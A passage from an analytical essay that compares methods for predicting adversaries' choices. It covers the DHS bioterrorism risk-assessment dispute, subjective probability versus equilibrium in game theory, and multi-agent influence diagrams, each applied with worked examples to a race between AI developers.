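DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review before it came out. It mainly answered that the experts had already taken terrorists' intelligence into account. Intelligence analysts had discussed what terrorist groups wanted and how they made decisions, and had then given probabilities that reflected this. According to DHS, a member of the committee had agreed at a meeting that an analyst could well do so. A probability of 0.3 that a group chooses anthrax could therefore come from careful strategic reasoning, but a reader cannot check this from the number.

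DHS also criticised the committee's alternatives, in which terrorists choose whatever does the most damage, as worst-case planning. To choose the most damaging attack, terrorists would have to know how each early decision affects the final death toll, and even the US government's own models couldn't always predict that. A realistic model would need the damage that terrorists expect to cause, and DHS had no data on their expectations. This is a serious objection, because the alternatives would still rely on a guess about what terrorists believe, even though they remove the need to guess what terrorists will do.

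Other parts of the response are less persuasive. DHS had asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll specialists, who disagreed about whether probabilities were appropriate. Their disagreement suggests that the question is open, but not that the assessment is reliable. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the rankings, but two analyses from one department could easily share the same mistakes about terrorists. Its stronger point was that the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) had called the method "adequate but incomplete", a much milder judgement than the final one.

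Ezell and von Winterfeldt set out a fuller defence in 2010 with three colleagues, including the manager of the DHS assessment. This is the article that lists the four ways to arrange a defender's and a terrorist's choices. It measures risk with a formula that security analysts often use:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success if attacked × consequences of success

Ezell and colleagues argue that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows now. An engineer's probability that a valve will stick depends on what the engineer knows about its maintenance. Ezell and colleagues see no fundamental difference between that probability and the probability that terrorists will attack a port. If the government adds a new defence, experts can reassess the probability of an attack in light of it.

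They also think numbers make intelligence judgements more precise. An analyst who calls an attack "likely" might mean 55 per cent or 90 per cent. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, those two readings differ by 35,000 expected deaths.

Reassessment is a good answer in principle, as it was for the two laboratories, but it has the same drawback, because the experts have to go through every defence under consideration before the government chooses one. Parnell and colleagues complain that the DHS tool didn't make it easy to evaluate different strategies. A single ranking based on the defences of 2006 could show which agents were most worrying, but not which new defence would reduce the risk most.

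### Rankings that attackers can use

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox, who had both served on the committee, replied to Ezell and colleagues in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They first consider attackers who learn the results of the defender's analysis.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the government may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, and carries out the one in the middle. Any order the experts choose will be wrong, because the attacks they put at the top will then have no chance of happening.

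A less confident attacker might instead trust the defender's experts and attempt whatever they think is most likely to succeed. The experts' ranking would then correctly predict where the attack comes, but a random ranking would have done so equally well, because the attacker would have followed that too.

Both cases require the attacker to see the ranking. The 2006 assessment was secret, so these examples are a better argument against publishing a ranking than against making one.

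Brown and Cox also criticise the second term of the formula, the probability of success if attacked, because it depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 50 per cent will succeed 75 per cent of the time, and one who waits for at least 90 per cent will succeed 95 per cent of the time. The target is equally well protected in both cases. An expert who doesn't know how long the attacker is willing to wait can't give the right figure.

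### Two ports

Brown and Cox's best-developed example works even if the analysis stays secret. A terrorist group can attack port A or port B, but not both. Both sides know at the outset that an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an unprotected port would kill a million people. The government can either protect one port heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut the deaths at either to 200,000. The group cares only about succeeding, so it attacks whichever port gives it the better chance.

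If the group learns nothing more, it attacks B. The expected number of lives saved is then

protecting B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

protecting both: 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000

The government should protect B. But now suppose that the group can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case the group attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise the group attacks A instead, with a 30 per cent chance of success:

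protecting B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

protecting both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Protecting both is now better by 36,000 lives. This result depends on assuming that the attacker will learn more before acting and that what it learns could change its choice. If research could only move B's chance of success to 40 or 80 per cent and A's to 25 or 35 per cent, the attacker would choose B whatever it found, and protecting B alone would again be right.

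A government may not know what the group is able to find out. Brown and Cox recommend "robust optimisation", which means listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Their numbers give these expected deaths:

| Defence | Group can research neither port | Group can research B | Group can research both |
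|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| B alone | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

(The last column follows Brown and Cox in assuming that the group attacks A if it finds that either attack would work.)

Protecting both ports is the robust choice, because the worst case is then 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. But protecting both doubles the expected deaths if the group can't research either port.

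A government willing to assign a probability to the group's research can weigh the two possibilities. If the only doubt is whether the group can research B, protecting both ports is better when the probability that it can is above 62.5 per cent. The example therefore shows that the analyst needs a node for what the attacker will learn, not that an attacker's choice can't be given a probability. Brown and Cox agree that an analyst could add such a node.

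They are less careful when they claim that the government faces the lowest risk if the group can research both ports. The group would attack less often, because it would call off its plans 28 per cent of the time, but it would call off only the attacks that were going to fail. With no defences, the expected deaths would be 720,000, compared with 600,000 if the group could research neither port.

### Can experts allow for what they don't know?

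In Brown and Cox's last example, type A attacks have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B attacks 11 per cent, so the government decides to defend against type A. It doesn't know that some of the attackers belonged to an elite.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
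| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks are easier for both groups. They look harder overall only because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of them. If the new defence pushes everyone towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles, although the government expected the overall rate to fall. The 91 per cent figure comes from only 11 attacks, but the example is hypothetical and the reversal doesn't depend on the small sample.

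Ezell and his co-author Andrew Collins objected in a letter that Brown and Cox had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. They also complained that toy examples don't prove other methods would work on a real terrorism assessment.

Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. Nobody who has seen only the bottom row of the table could work out that type B attacks are easier. Brown and Cox also point out that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is correct, and their counterexample disproves the claim that the formula is always a useful guide to spending. But Ezell and Collins are right that a counterexample to one method is no evidence that another would do better with real data.

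The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that expert probabilities for such events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins pointed to a US military programme for predicting foreign crises, which aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that programme which found that simple models could come close to the target mainly by predicting that current conflicts would continue. Such models fail to predict when conflicts start or end. Similarly, a model that predicted AI developers would carry on as before could be accurate for years but miss the first time one of them stopped.

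If experts are this poor at judging adversaries, the alternatives are less reliable too. To model an attacker's decision, someone has to judge what the attacker wants and can find out, and governments would often have to ask the same experts.

### Attackers who watch the defender

The group in the two-port example never reacts to the government's defences. They reduce the number of deaths, and the group cares only about whether its attack succeeds. The committee was worried about attackers who do react, and the seventh chapter of its report, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes three models of them. One is a decision tree in which the terrorists' choices become decision nodes, and another comes from game theory. The third is a "defender-attacker-defender" model with three stages:

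1. The government invests in defences that the attacker can see.
2. The attacker chooses the attack with the greatest expected damage.
3. The government limits the damage with whatever it has already bought.

The government solves the problem backwards. It works out the best attack against each set of defences, then picks the defences for which that attack does the least damage. The two ports illustrate the calculation if the group now wants to kill as many people as possible and can't research either port.

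| Defence | Expected deaths if it attacks A | Expected deaths if it attacks B | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 300,000 | 60,000 | A |
| A alone | 30,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Both, lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | B |

The government should protect both ports, which leaves 120,000 expected deaths. An analyst who assumed that the group would attack B regardless would protect B alone and expect 60,000 deaths, but the group would switch to A and expected deaths would actually be 300,000. Reassessment would prevent the error if somebody asked the experts where the group would attack once B was well protected.

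DHS's objection to worst-case planning also matters, because the group may not notice that B is well protected and may attack it anyway. Protecting B alone results in 60,000 expected deaths if the group doesn't notice and 300,000 if it does. That means fewer expected deaths than protecting both ports, as long as the chance of the group noticing is below 25 per cent. So a government that always assumes an observant attacker will sometimes choose the wrong defence.

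Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, combine the three stages with chance nodes. The government's investments and the attacker's choices are decisions, while the attack's success, detection and consequences are uncertain. They try the model on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data and argue that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the total risk. The underestimate follows from assuming that the attacker picks the most damaging option, which is always at least as bad as an average over all the options. DHS disputed whether real terrorists come close to finding that option.

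*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams, game theory and several other methods to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It finds that experts have difficulty giving probabilities for an attacker's decisions directly, particularly when the attacker will adapt to the defence. Methods that model the attacker break this judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts when the defender acts. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, applies one such method, adversarial risk analysis, to allocating defences.

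This claim is more modest than the committee's and more convincing. Merrick and Parnell present the newer methods as extensions of decision analysis and game theory, and an analyst who uses them still needs subjective probabilities. Their comparison covers the methods' assumptions, inputs and results on an invented problem, so it can't establish which method best predicts real attacks, and bioterrorism has been too rare for anyone to test that.

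The National Academies' 2023 report, which recognises both approaches, covers nuclear war as well as nuclear terrorism, so it deals with two very different kinds of actor. A terrorist group might want a nuclear explosion for its own sake. A company racing to build advanced AI is more like a state in a nuclear crisis, which usually wants to avoid an explosion but may risk one to gain something else.

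### Terrorists and AI developers

The precedent from terrorism risk assessment applies almost unchanged to people who misuse AI. The SaferAI models hold the number of attackers constant when their chance of success changes, and a criminal who finds one target too well protected can pick another. Developers differ from terrorists in ways that affect which model is appropriate.

Most importantly, developers don't aim to cause a catastrophe. The committee's optimisation model assumes that the attacker wants to maximise what the defender wants to minimise. The National Academies' chapter supports this assumption by citing a captured al-Qaeda training manual. Under the same assumption, both laboratories would race however much a catastrophe would cost them, and the risk would be 20 per cent. But both actually take care once that cost reaches 70, which lowers the risk to 2 per cent. A regulator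 using the worst-case model would then overestimate the risk tenfold and conclude that a liability law was useless.

Developers also publish much of what they do, including safety policies and test results. Like the group that researches port B, a developer often learns something important before it acts, because it tests a model before deciding whether to release it. But a regulator can require the developer to share the results. If the government in the two-port example learned what the group had learned, and could move its heavy protection in time, expected deaths would fall from 144,000 to

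0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 100,000 = 72,000

Disclosure is incomplete because a developer such as Anthropic still decides which of its models count as highly capable. But developers release models often enough for analysts to check their forecasts against what happens, so expert probabilities are easier to defend for routine releases than for bioterrorism.

Finally, a regulator can bargain with developers by offering them something they want, such as a rule that also binds their rivals. DHS could try to make attacks harder or less attractive, but it couldn't negotiate a verifiable treaty with al-Qaeda. An expert who correctly predicts how long Anthropic will voluntarily wait before using a new model to improve future ones could badly underestimate how long it would agree to wait under a law that bound all developers.

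## Subjective probability or equilibrium: two ways to predict another actor's choice

Game theorists argued about probabilities for other people's choices long before the bioterrorism assessment. In 1982, *Management Science* published an exchange between Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, of Carnegie Mellon University, and the economist John Harsanyi. They disagreed about whether a player needs the idea of equilibrium to predict an opponent. An expert who studies two rival states and gives each a 60 per cent chance of racing is doing roughly what Kadane and Larkey recommended.

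### Kadane and Larkey's argument

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book launched game theory, defined a probability as a long-run frequency (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017, *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*). A decision made only once has no such frequency. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) starts instead from the subjective view, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something. On this view, a player can assign a probability to an opponent's next move just as to tomorrow's weather.

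Levi (1997), in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*, summarises their case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational player chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, given its probabilities for the other players' moves.
2. No principle of rationality tells it what those probabilities should be.
3. Whether the other players are rational, and what they want and believe, are questions of fact.
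4. The player should answer these questions using all the evidence it has, including how the others have behaved before.
5. Players can do all this without ending up in a Nash equilibrium.

The earlier example of two laboratories shows how the last step can happen. If each loses 55 in a catastrophe, a laboratory expects to do better by racing when it puts its rival's chance of racing below 6/11, or about 55 per cent. Suppose each puts that chance at 40 per cent. Racing then has an expected payoff of 0.3 and taking care 0.14, so both race and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Both choices are rational given the laboratories' beliefs, but they aren't an equilibrium, because each laboratory would have done better to take care given that the other raced.

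Kadane and Larkey did not object to studying players who believe their opponents are rational, but they denied that a rational player must believe this. They also thought the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more on the subjective view than in conventional game theory. One likely reason is that repetition gives players evidence about each other.

### Harsanyi's reply

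Harsanyi (1982), in a comment also called *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that this approach throws away an important piece of information. His argument has four steps:

1. In the games that interest game theorists, the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.
2. This is information about what they will do.
3. A player's probabilities should reflect all the information it has.
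4. Some probabilities are therefore unreasonable, and game theory's task is to find out which.

He added that the theory is useful even when players don't expect complete rationality, because it can help them form reasonable expectations.

Harsanyi is clearly right if a catastrophe lowers each laboratory's payoff by only 40, because each laboratory then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. An analyst who knows this and believes that laboratory B is rational has to give B a 100 per cent chance of racing, rather than 60 per cent.

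Kadane and Larkey could accept this example, but they would say that the analyst has to establish B's payoffs and rationality from evidence, whereas Harsanyi's first step takes them as given. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone has this information than about how to use it.

They also had different aims. Harsanyi was describing how players should act when they all expect rational play. In a second article, *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, Kadane and Larkey (1983) complained that researchers often confuse such claims with claims about how people do act, and blamed poor methods of checking models against reality. A risk analyst needs to know what developers will do, so knowing what they should do helps only to the extent that they do it.

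### What mutual rationality rules out

Game theorists have worked out how much follows from Harsanyi's first step. They call a choice "rationalizable" if a rational player could make it while believing that the others are rational, that the others believe everyone is rational, and so on without end. Tan and Werlang characterise what this chain of beliefs implies. To find the rationalizable choices in a two-player game, an analyst deletes every choice that isn't a best response to any belief about the other player, then repeats this with the remaining choices until there is nothing left to delete.

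Suppose a catastrophe would cost laboratory A 40 and laboratory B 55. A does best by racing whatever B does, so the analyst deletes A's option of taking care. B does best by taking care if A races, so the analyst then deletes B's option of racing. This leaves one outcome: A races, B takes care and the risk is 10 per cent. An expert who knows these costs and still gives B a 60 per cent chance of racing must think either that B might act irrationally or that B might underestimate A's chance of racing. Either could be true, but the expert should be able to say which.

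If a catastrophe lowers each laboratory's payoff by 55, the analyst can't delete any options. A can race because it expects B to take care, and it can explain B's caution by assuming that B expects A to race. B can reason the same way about A. Both then race, even though their beliefs are consistent with mutual rationality.

So mutual rationality alone doesn't lead to equilibrium. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, Spohn (1982) reconstructs the usual argument that it does, which starts from the premise that a theory of rational play should survive being made public. If the theory picked out one choice for each player, everyone could use it to predict everyone else. Nobody should then have a reason to choose differently, so the choices must form an equilibrium. Spohn replies that this proves only that *if* the theory picks out one choice for each player, those choices form an equilibrium.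 The theory may not narrow the options down that far.

Spohn's position is between the two sides. He thinks a player needs only probabilities for the others' actions, and that people often treat one another like traffic or the weather without going wrong. In his view, game theory begins when a player starts to work out what the others want and believe. Tsebelis is less tolerant and considers it a fallacy to treat a rational opponent like the weather.

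### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tried to reconcile subjective probability with equilibrium. He thought the usual defence of Nash equilibrium was close to circular, because each player has a reason to play its part only if it believes the other will too. His theorem starts from three assumptions:

- There is a set of possible states of the world, and each state specifies everything relevant, including what every player does.
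- All the players start with the same probabilities for these states, called a common prior. Each then learns something about which state is the true one, and they may learn different things.
- In every state, each player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it knows.

Under these assumptions, the probabilities of the players' actions form a correlated equilibrium. This means that if a mediator picked a combination of actions at random, using these probabilities, which everyone knows, and privately told each player its own action, no player could gain by disobeying as long as the others obeyed.

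Here is a correlated equilibrium for the two laboratories when a catastrophe costs each of them 55:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 25% | 37.5% |
| A races | 37.5% | 0% |

If the mediator tells A to race, A knows that B will take care, so racing is its best response. If the mediator tells A to take care, the chance that B has heard "race" is 0.375/0.625, or 60 per cent. This is above 6/11, so A does better to obey. The same is true for B. The risk of catastrophe is

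0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%

which is lower than in any of the game's Nash equilibria. Aumann gives a similar example using the game of chicken, in which correlation earns each player 5, compared with 4⅔ when they randomise independently.

The mediator is only a way of explaining the idea. In Aumann's version, nobody needs to randomise, and the probabilities express what players don't know about each other. For example, A might race because its engineers have just made a breakthrough, which B knows is possible but can't observe. Correct estimates of the chance that B races can therefore differ, depending on what the estimator knows. The chance is 60 per cent for A when A is taking care, zero for A when A is racing, and 37.5 per cent for an outside forecaster.

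The theorem also limits what the forecaster can believe. A races only when it thinks B's chance of racing is at most 6/11. If A's beliefs come from the correct probabilities, B takes care in at least 5/11 of the cases in which A races. The same holds with the laboratories swapped. So both race at most 37.5 per cent of the time, and the average of their chances of racing is at most 69 per cent. The risk must be between about 7.6 and 13.8 per cent.

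A forecaster who gives each laboratory a 90 per cent chance of racing must therefore reject at least one assumption, perhaps the estimate of 55 or the laboratories' rationality. A 60 per cent chance for each is consistent with these assumptions, but only if the laboratories' choices are correlated. The probability that both race is then between 20 and 33 per cent, rather than the 36 per cent that comes from multiplying 0.6 by 0.6. In this example, accounting for the correlation hardly changes the risk, which is between 12 and 12.3 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent if the choices are treated as independent.

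### The common prior

These limits disappear if the laboratories don't share a prior, because only the common prior prevents A from being consistently wrong about B. Without it, A might be convinced that B nearly always takes care, while B is just as convinced that A does. Both would then race every time, and the risk would be 20 per cent. Their choices would still be rationalizable.

Aumann defends the assumption by arguing that people should assign different probabilities only if they have had different information and experience. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that the assumptions behind his theorem demand too much of real players. They also argue that the priors explain nothing, because a theorist who already knows which equilibrium the players are in can construct a prior to fit it, but this does not help a player who is still deciding. *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*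 similarly treats the priors as a mathematical artefact that the players never believe.

This objection weakens game theory more as advice for players than as a check on forecasts. Aumann says his model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will choose. A risk analyst is in that position and can use the theorem to test whether a set of probabilities makes sense, without assuming that anyone at a laboratory has thought about priors.

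It is still doubtful that developers' beliefs agree closely enough for the test to be reliable. Two companies can read the same safety results and disagree about how dangerous a system is. Repeated experience might make their expectations about each other agree, but they have never been through the most dangerous stages of a race.

### Level-k reasoning

Another way to predict choices is to assume that people think about each other for only a few steps. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player isn't strategic and might choose at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) reports that people rarely go beyond level 2 in experiments, except in highly structured games such as chess.

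Suppose that a level-0 laboratory races half the time. This is below 6/11, so a level-1 laboratory races. A level-2 laboratory expects its rival to race, and therefore takes care. If B has a 20 per cent chance of being at level 0, a 50 per cent chance of being at level 1 and a 30 per cent chance of being at level 2, its chance of racing is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 60%

This figure changes with the laboratories' incentives, unlike an expert's bare estimate of 60 per cent. If a published rule forces A to take care, B knows what A will do and races at both level 1 and level 2, so its chance of racing rises to 90 per cent. If a liability law raises the cost of a catastrophe to 70, only a level-0 laboratory races, and the chance falls to 10 per cent.

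The method's weakness is that its results depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about level 0. If a level-0 laboratory races 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, a level-1 laboratory takes care and a level-2 laboratory races. B's chance of racing then falls from 60 to 42 per cent, even though level-0 laboratories race more often. An analyst would need good evidence about how level-0 laboratories behave before relying on either figure.

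Banks and colleagues use level-k reasoning in adversarial risk analysis to turn a model of the opponent's thinking into a probability. They argue that equilibrium is a poor predictor because behavioural economists have repeatedly found that people don't act as game theory prescribes. They also object that two players may each aim for a different equilibrium. This would be disastrous for the two laboratories, because if each aimed for the equilibrium in which it alone races, both would race. Banks and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but concede that none of their objections is decisive and that all the methods take a lot of work.

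The payoff experiment discussed with the Lucas critique also supports modelling how people actually choose. But these findings come from volunteers in experiments, and a company with lawyers, analysts and months to decide may think further ahead than they do. It may also have to reconcile departments that want different things.

### Role-play about an AI race

Larrouy and Lecouteux suggest that people predict others by imagining what they would do in the other's place. They warn that this can fail if the other person has different beliefs or reasons differently. In experiments, people relied too much on their own point of view when doing this. In a role-play exercise, someone else plays the rival, so no one has to imagine both sides at once.

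The main exercise of this kind for AI is *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. A specialist in elicitation, the structured questioning of experts, asked the three senior facilitators what they had learned.

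The facilitators reported that the companies generally end up racing each other, and that they tell governments safety is important but often give it low priority internally. Cooperation is difficult and usually happens only when governments impose it. Even after an agreement to slow down, players struggle to trust each other and deception is common. Races often end with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Government policy tends to be slow and reactive.

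These results support treating the teams as strategic actors, since players respond to what they think their rivals are doing, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a race is. The game "specifically deals with conditions resembling a race", so the designers chose a setting in which players would probably compete. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. If a race had broken out in 40 of the 43 games, that wouldn't mean there was a 93 per cent chance of a race between real states.

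Another limitation is that the players aren't the people who run the companies and countries, and they don't lose a company or a war if they play badly. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The findings are also the facilitators' judgements about what happened "often" or "generally", and the facilitators helped write the paper. Since the same few people ran the games under broadly similar rules, the 43 games provide less evidence than 43 independent experiments would.

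The game is more useful for finding reactions that an analyst has overlooked. Theft of AI models or of the secrets behind them was one of the most common events across all the games. An analyst whose model lets a leading developer keep its lead might therefore add a node for theft, but would need another source for the node's probability.

### A 60 per cent chance that states race

Suppose an expert says that each of two states has a 60 per cent chance of racing, and that the states face the same choices as the two laboratories. The expert might have one of several reasons for the figure:

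- **Habit.** Each state races 60 per cent of the time for domestic reasons and pays no attention to the other.
- **Doubt about costs.** There is a 60 per cent chance that a catastrophe would cost each state only 40, in which case both race whatever the other does. Otherwise it would cost each of them 70, and both take care.
- **Limited reasoning.** A catastrophe would cost each state 55, and the states think about each other in the mixture of levels described above.

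The table shows the risk of catastrophe in each case, and what happens if a published commitment forces state A to take care.

| Reason for the 60% | Risk now | Risk if A is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Doubt about costs | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Limited reasoning | 12.3% | 9.2% |

The 60 per cent figure alone is enough to estimate the current risk, because all three reasons lead to nearly the same answer. It is also enough to estimate the effect of the commitment in the first two cases, where B would act the same way regardless of what A does. In the third case, B takes advantage of A's restraint, so an analyst who kept B's probability at 60 per cent would expect the commitment to reduce the risk by 5.5 percentage points instead of 3.1.

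The first two reasons lead to different predictions when a policy changes how much a state would lose in a catastrophe. If an agreement raised that loss to 70 for both states, the risk would stay at 12.3 per cent if the states were acting out of habit, but would fall to 2 per cent if the expert had only been unsure about their losses. An analyst who wants to compare policies should therefore ask the expert what would make a state stop racing, as well as how likely it is to race.

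## Diagrams that give several actors decisions

An expert who explains what would make a state stop racing gives the analyst more information than a probability would, but the analyst needs a model that can use it. An ordinary influence diagram represents only one actor's aims. Several other kinds of model can represent the aims of more than one actor, and the race between two laboratories is small enough to work through by hand in each of them.

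### Multi-agent influence diagrams

In a multi-agent influence diagram, every decision node and every utility node belongs to a particular actor. The diagram for the race has six nodes. Each laboratory has a decision (race or take care) and a utility, and the two chance nodes represent who wins the prize and whether a catastrophe happens. Arrows run from both decisions to both chance nodes, and from there to the utilities. No arrow leads into a decision, because neither laboratory can see what the other has done.

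Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, show how to find which decisions the analyst must solve together. B's decision is "strategically relevant" to A's if A can't choose well without considering how B will decide. The analyst can test for this by tracing the diagram's arrows, before putting in any payoffs. In the race, each decision is relevant to the other, so the analyst has to solve them together. If each laboratory loses 55 in a catastrophe, doing so gives the three equilibria found earlier.

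Now suppose that B sees A's choice before making its own, which adds an arrow from A's decision to B's. B no longer has to predict A, so the analyst can solve B's decision first. B races if A takes care, and takes care if A races. Knowing this, A expects 4.5 from racing and −5.5 from taking care, so it races. B then takes care, which leaves one solution instead of three, with a risk of 10 per cent.

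The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which B threatens to race whatever A does. If A believes the threat, it takes care, and B races without having to carry out the threat. But if A raced anyway, B would get −6 by racing and −5.5 by taking care, so it would take care. Solving B's decision first removes this equilibrium and leaves a "subgame perfect" equilibrium, in which every actor's plan is its best response even in situations that never arise.

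Solving a game in parts can save a lot of work. Suppose a regulator decides whether to adopt each of four policies, and both laboratories see the result before choosing between two options each. There are 16 combinations of policies, so the analyst can solve 16 small games with four cells each, 64 cells in all, and then find the regulator's best choice. Otherwise, the analyst needs one table of complete plans. Each laboratory's plan must include a choice for each of the 16 combinations, so each laboratory has 65,536 possible plans and the table has about 69 billion cells.

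The diagrams can also be much smaller than game trees, which draw a separate branch for every sequence of choices. Nowicki's *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* describes Koller and Milch's example, in which landowners along a new road each put up one of three types of building. With 10 landowners, the tree has 59,049 endpoints, while the diagram has about 30 variables. According to *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021), breaking up a large diagram may make it exponentially faster to solve. The paper adds that game trees sometimes suit problems in which the available options depend on earlier events. A race in which a government might shut down one laboratory could be such a problem.

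Splitting the game doesn't help if every actor has to predict every other, as five laboratories choosing at the same time would. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, point out that if a game has several equilibria, the exact solution methods pick one arbitrarily. In the simultaneous race, a program might output the equilibrium where only A races when it could just as well have output the one where only B does.

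Gal and Pfeffer also describe how an analyst who has solved for a decision's strategy can turn the decision node into a chance node, with the strategy as its probability table. Doing this for every decision produces an ordinary Bayesian network.

### Public and secret interventions

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* extends these diagrams to causal games, which are multi-agent influence diagrams whose arrows all represent causal influence. An analyst can therefore use a causal game to work out what would happen if someone intervened. In the "mechanised" version of a causal game, every variable has an extra parent, which is the actor's decision rule for a decision (such as "race with probability 6/11") and the probability table for a chance node.

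Arrows between the extra nodes show what each actor takes into account when choosing its rule. In the race, an arrow runs from A's rule to B's and another runs back. This loop is allowed because it connects only the rules, and the original diagram still has no loops.

A secret intervention changes A's choice and leaves both rules alone. A public one changes A's rule, and B's rule then adjusts. The results of making A take care depend on which equilibrium the laboratories were in:

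| Before the intervention | Risk before | A secretly made to take care | A publicly made to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A races | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Only B races | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both randomise | 11.3% | 6.4% | 10% |

A causal game gives all three answers for the secret intervention, because the diagram contains no basis for choosing one equilibrium over the others. The public intervention has only one answer, because B's best response to a careful rival is to race.

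In the paper's own example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm that can see only the worker's education decides whether to offer a job. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. If someone secretly makes the worker go, the worker's expected payoff could be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on how the firm was already treating graduates. If a publicly announced lottery decides who goes, the firm can no longer learn anything about a worker from a degree, so it does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

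*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to interventions that only some actors know about. Suppose only A is racing, and a regulator privately agrees a penalty with A that raises A's loss in a catastrophe from 55 to 70. A stops racing. If B doesn't find out, it continues to take care and the risk falls to 2 per cent, but if B does find out, it races and the risk stays at 10 per cent. The agreement therefore reduces the risk only while it stays secret, which might not be long if the laboratories hire each other's staff.

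The extra nodes also show how laboratories react to changes unrelated to regulation. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes a broader version of strategic relevance, under which a chance node's probability table is relevant to a decision if changing the table could change the best choice. The table for catastrophe is relevant to both laboratories' decisions. Suppose that better safeguards cut the risk by a quarter whatever the laboratories do, to 1.5 per cent if both take care, 7.5 per cent if one races and 15 per cent if both do. Racing is now the better choice for each laboratory whatever its rival does, so both race. If only one was racing before, the better safeguards have raised the risk from 10 to 15 per cent, whereas a model with fixed probabilities of racing would have predicted a fall to 7.5 per cent.

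These calculations all assume that each laboratory knows the payoffs and the risks, and knows that its rival knows them too. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* makes this assumption for simplicity and notes that an analyst could relax it, though this would make the model more complex.

### Actors who are wrong about each other

A network of influence diagrams lets each actor have its own model of the others. In Gal and Pfeffer's method, each node of the network is a "block", a multi-agent influence diagram that describes one way of making the decisions. Inside a block, an extra node holds the probability one actor assigns to another using a particular block to decide. An actor can therefore be mistaken about its rival, and two actors can disagree about a third.

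Suppose both laboratories have publicly pledged to take care. A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B will keep its pledge no matter what, and a 30 per cent chance that B will do whatever serves it best. B thinks the same about A. Each laboratory's model of its rival contains a model of itself, so the blocks form a loop, which this method allows. Gal and Pfeffer use the same probabilities in an example with two baseball managers, each of whom is unsure whether the other will follow the experts' advice or decide independently.

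A now believes that B will race with a probability of at most 30 per cent. This is below 6/11, so A does better to race, and B reaches the same conclusion about A. Each laboratory, having decided to race, expects a risk of

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%

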